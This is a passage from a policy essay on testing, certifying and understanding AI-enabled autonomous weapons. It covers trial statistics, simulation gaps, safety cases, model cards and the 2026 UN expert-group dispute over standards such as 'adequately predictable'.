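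How much a limit reduces the munition's usefulness depends partly on what the munition does when it loses its link. If it always disarms itself, the enemy can stop it with a jammer. Suppose 50 of 100 munitions lose the link, 35 of them after an operator has confirmed the target. If those 35 may continue and only the other 15 must disarm, the army keeps most of its strikes, and a person has still chosen every target. This compromise fails if the enemy jams the whole search area, because operators then can't confirm any targets. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for that case with tighter limits on targets and a fail-safe mechanism. On the plains, the commander would have to find a block with tanks and no civilians in it, or not launch the munition.

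## What testing can and cannot show

Even in a carefully chosen block, the munition may meet a digger that the reconnaissance drone missed. Testers can estimate how often it would attack a digger. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024), the rulebook for AI in the British armed forces, treats testing as critically important because it accepts that a learned model's individual decisions may be impossible to explain.

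### Specification, need and use

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need. Suppose the munition's specification requires it to recognise 95 per cent of armoured vehicles in daylight over farmland. Testers can verify this by counting how many it recognises. But the army now needs a munition that works on stony plains, so it can pass verification and still fail validation. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles had the same problem in 2003.

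Verification is harder when software has learned its rule from data. In hand-written software, engineers can usually trace each requirement, such as the gun's "ignore objects slower than the limit", to the code that carries it out. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this is often not possible with machine learning, because no part of the model corresponds to "ignore diggers". It requires developers to show instead that the training method and the data together achieve the purpose of the requirement.

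In operational testing, ordinary crews use the finished weapon under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires American testers to hold a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Testers must also assess whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. The manual covers models trained on labelled examples, such as the one in the munition, but excludes generative AI and systems that learn by trial and error because the test procedures for these are not yet mature.

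Good laboratory scores may not predict performance in the field. The European Defence Agency warns that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, says technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, developers could raise the munition's overall accuracy by improving its recognition of lorries, without reducing the number of diggers it attacks.

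### Why nobody can test everything

The gun's rule depends on a few measured quantities, so testers can try values on either side of each limit, but the munition has to work over whatever it flies over. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors that can affect an autonomous system, such as cloud, sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders and enemy action. It estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Forty yes-or-no conditions produce over a trillion combinations, and at one test a second, a trillion tests would take more than 31,000 years. Any such list also leaves out conditions nobody has thought of, such as crossing the date line in the case of the F-22.

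In combinatorial testing, testers choose tests so that every combination of a few conditions occurs at least once. For twenty yes-or-no conditions, eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair. The eight will include dust at dusk, dust by day, clear air at dusk and clear air by day, and all four combinations for each of the other 189 pairs. Testing every pair is a good way to find a fault that appears whenever two conditions coincide, but it may miss a fault that needs three conditions, or one that appears only once in a hundred encounters. To learn how often the munition errs, testers have to repeat trials and count the errors.

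### How many trials are enough

Let a trial be one encounter between the munition and a civilian vehicle, and a failure be an attack on that vehicle. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p* if a munition with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through all the trials without a failure:

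(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a rate of 1 in 100, testers need 299 trials without a failure, and for 1 in 1,000 they need 2,995. A good approximation is 3 ÷ *p*.

At ten flights a day with one encounter each, 2,995 trials take about ten months. To show the stricter figure separately in ten kinds of terrain, testers need 29,950 trials, which take more than eight years. This gives them 95 per cent confidence in the figure for each terrain on its own. For 95 per cent confidence in all ten figures at once, they would need about 53,000 trials.

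These numbers assume that no trial fails. If one does, the number of trials required rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even if the munition's true failure rate were 1 in 3,000, three times better than required, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the encounters the munition will have in war. Three thousand video frames of the same digger on the same afternoon amount to little more than one trial. Even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a munition that passes 200 civilian vehicles before it finds a tank has an 18 per cent chance of attacking one of them.

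### When a result lapses

Suppose the munition passes 2,995 trials over farmland, and the army then moves to the plains. Testing must start again unless someone can show that the differences between the two settings don't matter. That is hard to show for a learned model, which, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, can fail because of variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant.

The formula also assumes that nobody is choosing the conditions to make the munition fail, and an enemy can break that assumption. Suppose a certain pattern of netting makes the munition attack whatever is underneath, and only one vehicle in 10,000 carries it. Tests will probably miss the pattern, but an enemy who discovers it can put it on every decoy.

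Retraining can damage what a model already did well, so the Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. It also requires proof that the model continues to perform after substantial changes to the computer that runs it. American testers must consider whether compressing a model, for example to fit it on a smaller computer, has affected it.

Testers can run a new version on stored images in minutes, but repeated testing raises the chance that some version will pass by luck. Suppose developers submit twenty versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and errors unrelated to those of the others. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Developers who know which images caused failures can also correct those errors and little else. Keeping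 the independent test data from developers, as the American manual requires, makes such narrow corrections harder but does not stop versions from passing by luck.

### Simulation and the reality gap

Simulation allows far more trials. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, simulations that run faster than real time can put a system through trillions of scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a strategy updated in January 2026, calls realistic live testing of increasingly advanced systems within the UK neither practical nor affordable. Satellites can observe the tests, and British ranges can't easily reproduce the contested radio environment of a war. The ministry therefore wants to combine simulation with range tests and data from exercises and operations.

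Simulated testing is limited by the reality gap, the difference between the simulated world and the real one. Suppose the munition completes ten million simulated encounters without a failure. Testers can then be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in the simulator is below 1 in 3 million. But suppose the programmers left out the glint of low sun on a digger's cab, which makes the model classify the digger as a tank and occurs in one of every 200 real encounters. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, and another ten million simulated encounters won't reveal it. To find out whether the simulator omits anything important, testers have to compare it with live trials, and they need many trials to detect the omission of something rare.

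Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at ruling them out. A program can search millions of scenes for ones where a digger scores close to the threshold, and testers can then stage a few of them with a real digger. The guidebook likewise treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

### Proofs and safety arguments

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property in every state the specification allows. This suits the munition's fixed rules, such as the rule that it must never attack when its navigation software places it outside the boundary. A model checker, a program that works through every possible state of a design, can confirm that the design obeys this rule whatever score the recogniser produces. The proof holds regardless of what the recogniser has learned, which no number of flights could establish. False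 satellite signals can still defeat the rule by making the navigation software misjudge the munition's position.

Nobody can prove in the same way that the munition never attacks a digger, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are diggers. Engineers can sometimes prove something narrower that covers only one picture and its near copies. For example, they might prove that the model won't mistake a particular picture of a digger for a tank if the brightness of the pixels changes by less than 1 per cent.

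Someone has to combine the trials, simulations and proofs into a judgement. In a safety case, also called an assurance case, developers state a claim about the weapon, divide it into smaller claims, and give arguments and evidence for each. The main claim might be that the munition will very rarely attack a civilian vehicle on a permitted mission. It could depend on three others:

- The recogniser rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks, according to live and simulated trials.
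- The munition does not attack outside its boundary, according to the proof and to tests with false satellite signals.
- Crews launch it only in permitted conditions, according to exercises.

If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the three claims, the doubts could add up to 15 per cent, so the assessor could be only 85 per cent sure that all three are true. In practice, such percentages are partly guesswork, and the guidebook warns that overall confidence is hard to assess. The structure is still useful because it shows which evidence supports which claim. When the army moves to the plains, the first claim loses most of its support, but the proof about the boundary still holds.

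Developers who want approval may collect only favourable evidence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, advises that people who find no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough.

### After the weapon enters service

Complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and many of the worst failures are very rare. The US Department of Defense's guidebook therefore recommends that testing continue after a weapon enters service, using recorded data, reports from users and "red teams" who try to make the weapon fail. It also says that testers should support ways to return to an earlier version of the software if problems appear.

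This works well for the ship's gun, because the crew and the radar recordings are still there after it fires. But the munition destroys itself, often on ground the enemy holds. Suppose one strike in 20 on the plains is wrong, and the army can inspect one strike in ten. On average, it will make 200 strikes, ten of them wrong, before its inspectors confirm one mistake.

The Ministry of Defence requires users to monitor whether a system is still operating in the conditions it was designed for. Software could help the army discover a change in the surroundings before a launch by comparing the reconnaissance drone's pictures with the images from the munition's tests. A poor match would be a warning, though a good match wouldn't prove that the munition was safe to use.

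An update can also undermine a legal review, because the reviewer relied on tests of an earlier version. This supports the ICRC's call for a fresh review when an update affects targeting. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and at relevant later stages. But in its test strategy, the Ministry expects that some systems may need updates within minutes or hours, which would leave a lawyer little time to examine new test results.

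As a compromise, reviewers could decide in advance which changes need their approval. A clearer map display might not need another review, but a retrained recogniser would. Using the munition in terrain that the first review didn't consider should also require one, even if the software is unchanged. American programmes already have to set criteria that trigger new tests after a weapon enters service, and the same criteria could trigger legal reviews.

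### Certifying the weapon instead of supervising it

American policy already relies on testing for much of its control over autonomous weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, found that the Pentagon's 2012 directive concentrated on design and required rigorous verification, validation and realistic tests. They call this indirect control, as opposed to an operator's direct control. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

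In 2019 the engineer Mary Cummings, a former American fighter pilot, proposed relying more on certification than on the operator's control. She argued that people make many mistakes in combat and often can't exercise meaningful control, since even an attentive person takes about half a second to react. Under her proposal, a person would still certify that the target was legitimate, and rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon could identify and attack it better than people could in similar circumstances.

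Cummings thought a cruise missile aimed at a fixed, well-mapped target already met this standard. Weapons that relied on computer vision to find moving targets did not meet it in 2019. Cummings didn't expect them to in the near future, but thought armed forces would be obliged to use them if they ever did. Cummings also wanted to end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

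The proposal would shift effort from the supervisor of a dive, who may have 15 seconds, to testers, who have months. It is also stricter than British policy, under which it may be enough to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. But demonstrating superiority takes many trials. If people wrongly attack 2 in 100 civilian vehicles and the munition 1 in 100, testers need about 2,300 encounters for each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They also have to measure how often people err under the same conditions.

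A certificate is valid only for the conditions in which the weapon was tested, and somebody still has to choose where to use it. For a missile aimed at a mapped building, choosing the target settles most of those conditions. For the munition, the commander's choice of block determines how many diggers it passes. A recogniser with the same accuracy can hit mostly military targets in one place and mostly civilian ones in another, as the earlier example showed. Certification could therefore replace much of the supervision during a dive, but not the commander's judgement before launch.

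Cummings could reply that the certificate should include limits and the munition should not arm outside them. This would work for conditions the munition can measure, such as daylight or its position, but not for those it can't, such as whether a quarry has opened since the tests.

### Passing results to the commander

The commander therefore needs test results in a form that helps with that choice. The American manual requires model cards, short documents that describe a model's capabilities, limitations and performance. The Ministry of Defence requires every model for real-world use to come with its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. A card for the munition might include this table, with invented figures:

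| Conditions | Civilian vehicles encountered | Wrongful attacks | Failure rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, clear air | 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Farmland, dust | 299 | 0 | 1% |
| Stony plains, no diggers | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Stony plains, diggers only | 40 | 6 | 27% |
| Stony plains at dusk | 0 | – | Unknown |

"No failures in testing" would accurately describe each of the first three rows, but the thirty trials on the plains can't rule out a failure rate 95 times as high as the limit for clear farmland. The last row shows the commander where the testers have no evidence. The card should also state which version of the software the testers used, so that a crew can tell whether an update has made the card obsolete.

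A card is useful only if it helps people predict what the munition will do. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for tests of calibrated trust that can inform plans for using a system. Testers could give crews the card, show them twenty unfamiliar scenes and ask what the munition would attack in each. If the crews were often wrong, the testers would need to rewrite the card or improve the training, even if every figure on the card was correct.

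## How much understanding is enough

A commander who has read the munition's test card still has to decide whether they know enough to launch. Governments and international organisations have written standards for this decision, but nearly all of these standards depend on a word such as "appropriate" or "sufficiently", and someone else has to work out what that word requires.

### Official standards and their qualifiers

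In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used such that people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain their effects. Because the ban would cover use as well as design, the same munition could be legal over farmland but illegal over stony plains.

The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, "Traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how its developers made it and how to operate it. The department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons instead requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

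The directive's 2023 version also requires senior officials to approve many new autonomous weapons, once before development and again before the armed forces receive them. It exempts crew-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attack, so the gun would not need this approval but the munition probably would. The update ordered in June 2026 may change these rules.

Under the principle of understanding in Britain's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the relevant people must "appropriately" understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must make this possible. How much they must understand depends on their role and on the system. If nobody can fully explain a learned model, the armed forces must be able to audit the model or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is formally responsible, so the standard depends partly on how easily that person is satisfied.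 JSP 936 also allows the argument that an AI system is no riskier than what it replaces, a comparison of results that requires no particular depth of understanding.

The principles NATO adopted with its AI strategy in 2021 call for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Either NATO or its members can check whether an application is, so two allies could hold the same munition to different standards.

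| Standard | What it covers | Qualifier | Whose understanding or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC's proposed ban | The weapon's effects | Sufficiently | Not specified |
| US AI principles | Technology, development and operation | Appropriate | Relevant personnel |
| Directive 3000.09 | Decisions to use force | Appropriate | Commanders and operators |
| UK principles | Systems and their outputs | Appropriately | Relevant individuals |
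| NATO principles | AI applications | Appropriately | Not specified |

Engineers have also found the question difficult. An expert group convened by the IEEE Standards Association published *Ethical and Technical Challenges in the Development, Use, and Governance of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), which sorts the difficulties into ten groups, including the lack of a common language, human control, and testing. The report describes unsolved problems and doesn't set a threshold for adequate understanding. Until somebody decides what a crew must be able to do, engineers can't test whether it "appropriately" understands a weapon.

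The qualifiers are vague, but a standard without one would be impossible to meet, because nobody understands any weapon completely. The standards differ more seriously in what they require people to understand. If the munition's developers had recorded every training image and design choice but nobody had tested it over the plains, the records might satisfy the American principle, but the munition's effects there would still be too uncertain for the ICRC.

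### The dispute over "adequately"

The UN expert group tried to agree on a common standard. The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's member countries could block the text.

An earlier CCW GGE draft required autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The December 2025 version dropped these four terms and called on states to ensure, through testing and other measures, that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in an online consultation the following month pointed out that agreed language was missing.

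The terms returned that summer. The UN disarmament office's document list (UNODA, 2026) includes a new version of the text from 5 June and a draft report from 7 July. In August the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested deleting "adequately". He explained on 2 September that he wanted to remove ambiguous terms and make clear that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, must be predictable. His explanation appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software.

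Deleting the ambiguous word made the requirement much stricter. Turkey's delegate objected that, read literally, it required a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system, even one that people operated. France wanted the word back because total explainability might be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning.

Australia agreed and, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, asked for weapons to be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment" and to ensure that their functioning and effects comply with the law. Singapore also supported "adequately" or "sufficiently", noting that several delegations were still asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. The United Kingdom proposed "sufficiently predictable" and wanted a weapon's performance and outputs to be explainable to the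 people who make decisions about its development and use. It thought the text could omit "traceable" because the term was so close to "explainable".

Russia objected to the terms themselves. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that their meaning and practical application were unclear, and that Russia could not readily agree to a text that merely mentioned them but would help define them. The objection was fair, since even specialists use the words in different ways, but the group had only three days left of a three-year mandate. India would have accepted "predictable" and "reliable" with a suitable qualifier, but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which are not terms from the law of armed conflict. Israel took a similar view.

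The United States questioned the whole requirement, arguing that the law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon and that the text should connect understanding to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Pakistan's delegate had already called predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. The draft asked people to decide, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. They need predictability to anticipate how the weapon will behave, and their decision means little unless the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it behaves that way consistently. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to hold individuals to account. This argument gives each term a legal purpose, as the Americans wanted, but it doesn't establish how much predictability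 people need.

### What the group adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, the chair said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text would now ensure that a weapon "can be understood". The American delegation had proposed that phrase the day before.

The new wording applies the requirement to the weapon instead of to people. A munition with a clear 900-page manual can be understood, even if its commander has never opened the manual. The chair was right that a state can't guarantee what a commander understands, but it can examine commanders and withhold the weapon from those who fail. The new wording also doesn't specify who must be able to understand the weapon, and very few weapons would fail the requirement if an engineer with a laboratory and six months counts.

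The same draft dropped "explainable". In the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Chile and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots regret its removal. The draft also brought back a qualifier, asking for weapons to work in an "adequately reliable" manner. A speaker from Nottingham University said it was unclear what standard this set, and offered definitions of all four terms, describing them as familiar in AI and robotics. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it could not accept a weaker draft.

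The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is the transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. In it, the chair keeps the weaker verb, describing the measures for reducing risk as based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances "can be understood".

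According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations and set no new legal standard for human control. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) instead called the report a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations, although it did not fully reflect the group's progress.

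The report recommended that a review conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Austria argued that another mandate limited to discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, Jurist reported, so even the weaker standard is not in a treaty.

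### Five tests of adequacy

The negotiators argued over how strong the qualifier should be, but a qualifier needs a yardstick. Existing law and policy suggest five. A commander might understand a weapon well enough if:

- its results are likely to be at least as good as those of the alternative;
- nothing the commander could still find out would change the decision;
- a reasonable commander would proceed on the same information;
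- the commander could explain the attack afterwards;
- everyone involved followed an approved process.

These tests can give different answers about the same weapon, as some invented figures for the gun and the munition show.

**Comparing results.** Suppose the ship's crew can either leave the gun in automatic mode or approve each shot. In 1,000 hours at sea there is one missile attack, and a missile that gets through kills 40 sailors. If the crew approves each shot, the gun stops 70 per cent of missiles, so the average loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 lives. In automatic mode it stops 95 per cent, for an average loss of 2. But friendly jets return to the carrier during 100 of those hours, and in each such hour automatic mode has a one-in-50 chance of shooting down a jet with two people on board. That adds an average of 100 × 0.02 × 2 = 4 deaths. Automatic mode therefore passes this test, with an average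 of 6 deaths compared with 12 under manual approval, assuming that the crew never approves a shot at a jet.

The commander wants to destroy a column of tanks that will leave the plains within an hour. The army can send ten munitions, which nobody has tried over such ground, or fire a rocket barrage that would kill three civilians on average. The commander guesses that the model has a 20 per cent chance of failing on the plains. The munitions will kill five civilians on average if it fails and none if it works. The expected number of civilian deaths from the munitions is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so they are better than the barrage.

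This result depends on the choice of alternative. If the army lets the column go, no civilians die in an attack, although the tanks may kill some later. An army that wants to use a weapon can make it look good by comparing it with something worse. The result also depends on the 20 per cent figure, for which the commander has no evidence. Even the better of two attacks may be unlawful if it would cause excessive harm.

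**Looking for missing information.** The gun's crew could call the carrier at the start of each hour to ask whether any jets are due, and switch to manual approval if they are. The average loss would then be 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 lives, half the earlier figure. A crew that doesn't call therefore fails this test, even if the gun has been in service for decades. The test doesn't require a course on radar engineering, because the course wouldn't change what the crew does tonight.

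The munition's commander could learn a great deal from a month of unarmed flights. The army would then use the munitions if the model worked and the barrage if it didn't, for an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 civilian deaths instead of 1. But the column leaves in an hour. If the commander can't learn anything else useful in that time, they pass despite knowing almost nothing about how the munition will behave.

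This test resembles the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. But it can excuse preventable ignorance. If the army knew in spring that it might fight on the plains and ran no trials, the commander may pass the test in autumn, but the officers who planned the testing fail.

One way to judge whether a commander understands a weapon well enough is to ask what a reasonable commander would do. Judges already use a similar test for proportionality. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected. Israel's delegate similarly said in the United Nations transcript that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess expected harm from the information reasonably available.

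A reasonable captain would probably call the carrier, so the gun's crew fails here too. The munition is harder to judge because naval officers have decades of shared experience with close-in guns, but commanders have no comparable experience with learned recognisers sent to new terrain. Some competent commanders might launch to avoid the barrage, while others might refuse to rely on a guess. What seems reasonable also depends on training. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to engage early and trust the system, and many crews with the same training might have fired.

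**Explaining the attack afterwards.** People can explain a death well even if they failed to prevent it, so the gun meets this standard even if it shoots down a friendly jet. The radar recording would show that the jet's speed and course were within the limits, and the captain could say why the gun was in automatic mode.

The munition's commander could explain the decision to launch by citing the column, the hour and the barrage. But if a munition hit a digger and the strike destroyed the only copy of the munition's camera image, nobody might ever learn why it hit the digger. Whether the commander passes the test therefore depends on whether it covers the decision or the strike. Pakistan's argument requires it to cover both, because investigators need to know who chose to take the risk and what the weapon then did.

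**Checking the process** is the easiest test to apply, because an inspector can look for signed reviews, test reports and training records. The gun passes if the navy approved automatic mode and the crew followed the manual. The munition also passes if its legal review allowed attacks on armoured vehicles without mentioning terrain. But people can follow a process that was badly designed. American investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures.

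| Test | Gun in automatic mode, no call to the carrier | Untried munition, one hour to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Results as good as the alternative | Pass | Pass against the barrage, uncertain against letting the tanks go |
| No obtainable information would change the decision | Fail | Pass |
| A reasonable commander would proceed | Probably fail | Disputed |
| The commander could explain the attack | Pass | Pass for the decision, fail for the strike |
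| Everyone followed an approved process | Pass | Pass |

The gun is the best-understood weapon, but it fails a test that the least-understood one passes. This is because the tests apply to a decision made at a particular time, and the gun's crew ignored something it could easily have found out. Certifying a weapon as "adequately understood" therefore can't settle whether the crew using it at a given time knows enough.

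One could require a commander to pass all five. The gun's crew could do so by making a call, but the munition would stay on the ground. The army would then have to let the column go or fire the barrage, which the commander expects to kill three times as many civilians.

### Why there is no single threshold

The right level of confidence depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a weapon will work as expected, *G* the benefit if it does, and *L* the harm if it doesn't. Using it does more good than harm on average only if:

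*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

*p* must be above 50 per cent if the harm is as large as the benefit, above 91 per cent if it is ten times as large, and above 99 per cent if it is a hundred times as large. The same gun may need a higher threshold under a busy airline route than in mid-ocean, so any fixed percentage would be too strict in some places and too lax in others. Commanders can't look up *L* and *G*, because the law doesn't put civilian lives and military advantage on one numerical scale.

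States also disagree about who has to understand the weapon. The September draft called for guidance and training for those in the responsible chain of command and "in control" of the weapon. The chair had added "in" because the people who control a weapon may not be those in the wider chain of command. Israel wanted the word removed, partly because it might reopen the debate about human control, while the United Kingdom wanted to mention operators specifically. A general who approves the use of munitions across a region would need a different standard of understanding from the operator who launches one of them.

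Even the right threshold would be hard to apply, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write down how the devices worked. Similarly, a commander who feels familiar with the munition may discover gaps in their understanding only when asked what it would do near a quarry.

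New Zealand's delegate noticed a related problem with software updates. The draft required a new legal review if a change had a "substantial impact" on how a weapon chose its targets, but it might take a review to find out whether the impact was substantial. Judging whether understanding is adequate raises the same problem, because the commander can't tell whether an unknown fact about the model matters without knowing something about it.

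Outsiders could correct such misjudgements if they could see the evidence, but armed forces keep most of it secret. The UN drafts only encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. Before the adoption, Turkey said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. States have good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who knew that the munition responded to furrows could use them to deceive it. But secrecy also prevents a foreign government from knowing whether "adequately reliable" means one error in 10,000 encounters or one in ten.

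Checks after an attack are no more open to outside scrutiny. The September draft called for effective "internal" mechanisms to investigate possible violations, and Pakistan stressed that each state could design its own. Russia still considered the paragraph an attempt to interfere in internal affairs. The chair then cut it back so that it would not dictate how states organize their investigations.

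The people who set the standard may also benefit from a low one. A manufacturer wants to sell the munition, and an army under attack wants it quickly. Russia, which opposes new restrictions, also says that autonomous weapons have big advantages, according to the United Nations transcript of September's preparatory meeting. States without such weapons have the opposite incentive, because a high standard would restrain their better-armed neighbours. These incentives are a reason to be wary when a government assesses itself, though they don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

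In the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate argued that any responsible user must want a weapon to be reliable and predictable. This is persuasive for the gun, whose most likely victims include the navy's own pilots, but less so for the munition. When the munition hits a digger, the army loses a munition, but the driver's family suffers most of the harm and has no part in setting the threshold.

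### A flexible standard or a fixed ban

A flexible standard, such as "adequately predictable", is useful because it fits different weapons, roles and stakes. Military law already requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm, and courts have managed to apply both terms. A flexible standard also allows for a weapon, such as the gun, that nobody can fully explain but whose users have good evidence of how the weapon will behave. The standard can become stricter as testing improves, without a new treaty.

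Each state may interpret the standard to suit itself. Sri Lanka's delegate raised this concern about another phrase in the September draft, which asked people to consider certain factors in exercising control "as feasible". According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference, and that an army in intense fighting might claim that monitoring its weapons was unfeasible. An army could abuse "adequately" in the same way, by calling its knowledge adequate because it had no time to learn more.

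A fixed ban would take some decisions away from the commander. In a paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) singled out the draft's prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The United States objected that existing prohibitions already covered this. Israel objected that the word "anticipated" created a new legal standard that was unrealistic because the unexpected often happens in battle.

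These objections conflict, because a ban that adds nothing to the law can't also impose an impossible new duty. Israel's point about surprise would defeat a demand for certainty, but people can anticipate effects without being certain of them, as gunners do when they allow for the scatter of their shells. The munition's commander has no comparable knowledge of its errors on the plains.

Supporters of specific rules have a precedent in the 1996 protocol on mines. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that the protocol restates the general law and then adds restrictions designed for mines. Ireland's delegate, who called existing law "a floor, not a ceiling", noted that it even contains engineering parameters. Its failure limits for self-destructing mines are workable because each mine either destroys itself or doesn't, so testers can count the failures.

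Nobody can count understanding in this way, so a fixed rule would need a substitute. For example, states could forbid using a learned recogniser in any type of terrain until it had encountered 299 varied civilian vehicles there without attacking one. That would give 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was below one in 100. At ten encounters a day, the test would take a month. A lawyer could check the records without understanding the model. But an army could satisfy the rule by choosing 299 lorries and no diggers, and states would have to define what counts as a type of terrain.

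A ban can also increase civilian deaths. Suppose armies face 100 decisions like the commander's choice between the untried munitions and the barrage. If the model fails in 20 per cent of them, as the commander guessed, the munitions will kill 100 civilians and the barrages would kill 300. A ban that led armies to fire the barrages would then result in 200 more deaths. But if commanders are overconfident and the model fails in 80 per cent of cases, the munitions will kill 400, and the ban would save 100 lives. The death tolls are equal if the model fails in 60 per cent of cases. If some armies would respond to the ban by calling off the attack, the ban looks better.

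The choice therefore depends largely on how well commanders judge weapons they have little evidence about. A flexible standard lets them choose the less harmful attack if they judge well, but a rule that doesn't depend on their judgement may protect civilians better if they are often overconfident or under pressure to launch. The Patriot shootdowns and research on overconfidence give some reason to worry, but nobody has measured how often commanders misjudge weapons that use machine learning in new terrain.

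States can combine approaches. Norway and Switzerland, among others, want a "two-tier" agreement that prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. A fixed rule could cover the cases in which commanders have the least evidence, and a flexible standard could cover the others. Under the fixed rule, the munition could not attack on the plains until the army had completed its trials there. After that, its commander would still have to ask about quarries, and the gun's crew would still have to ask about returning jets, because past trials can't show what is in the area today.
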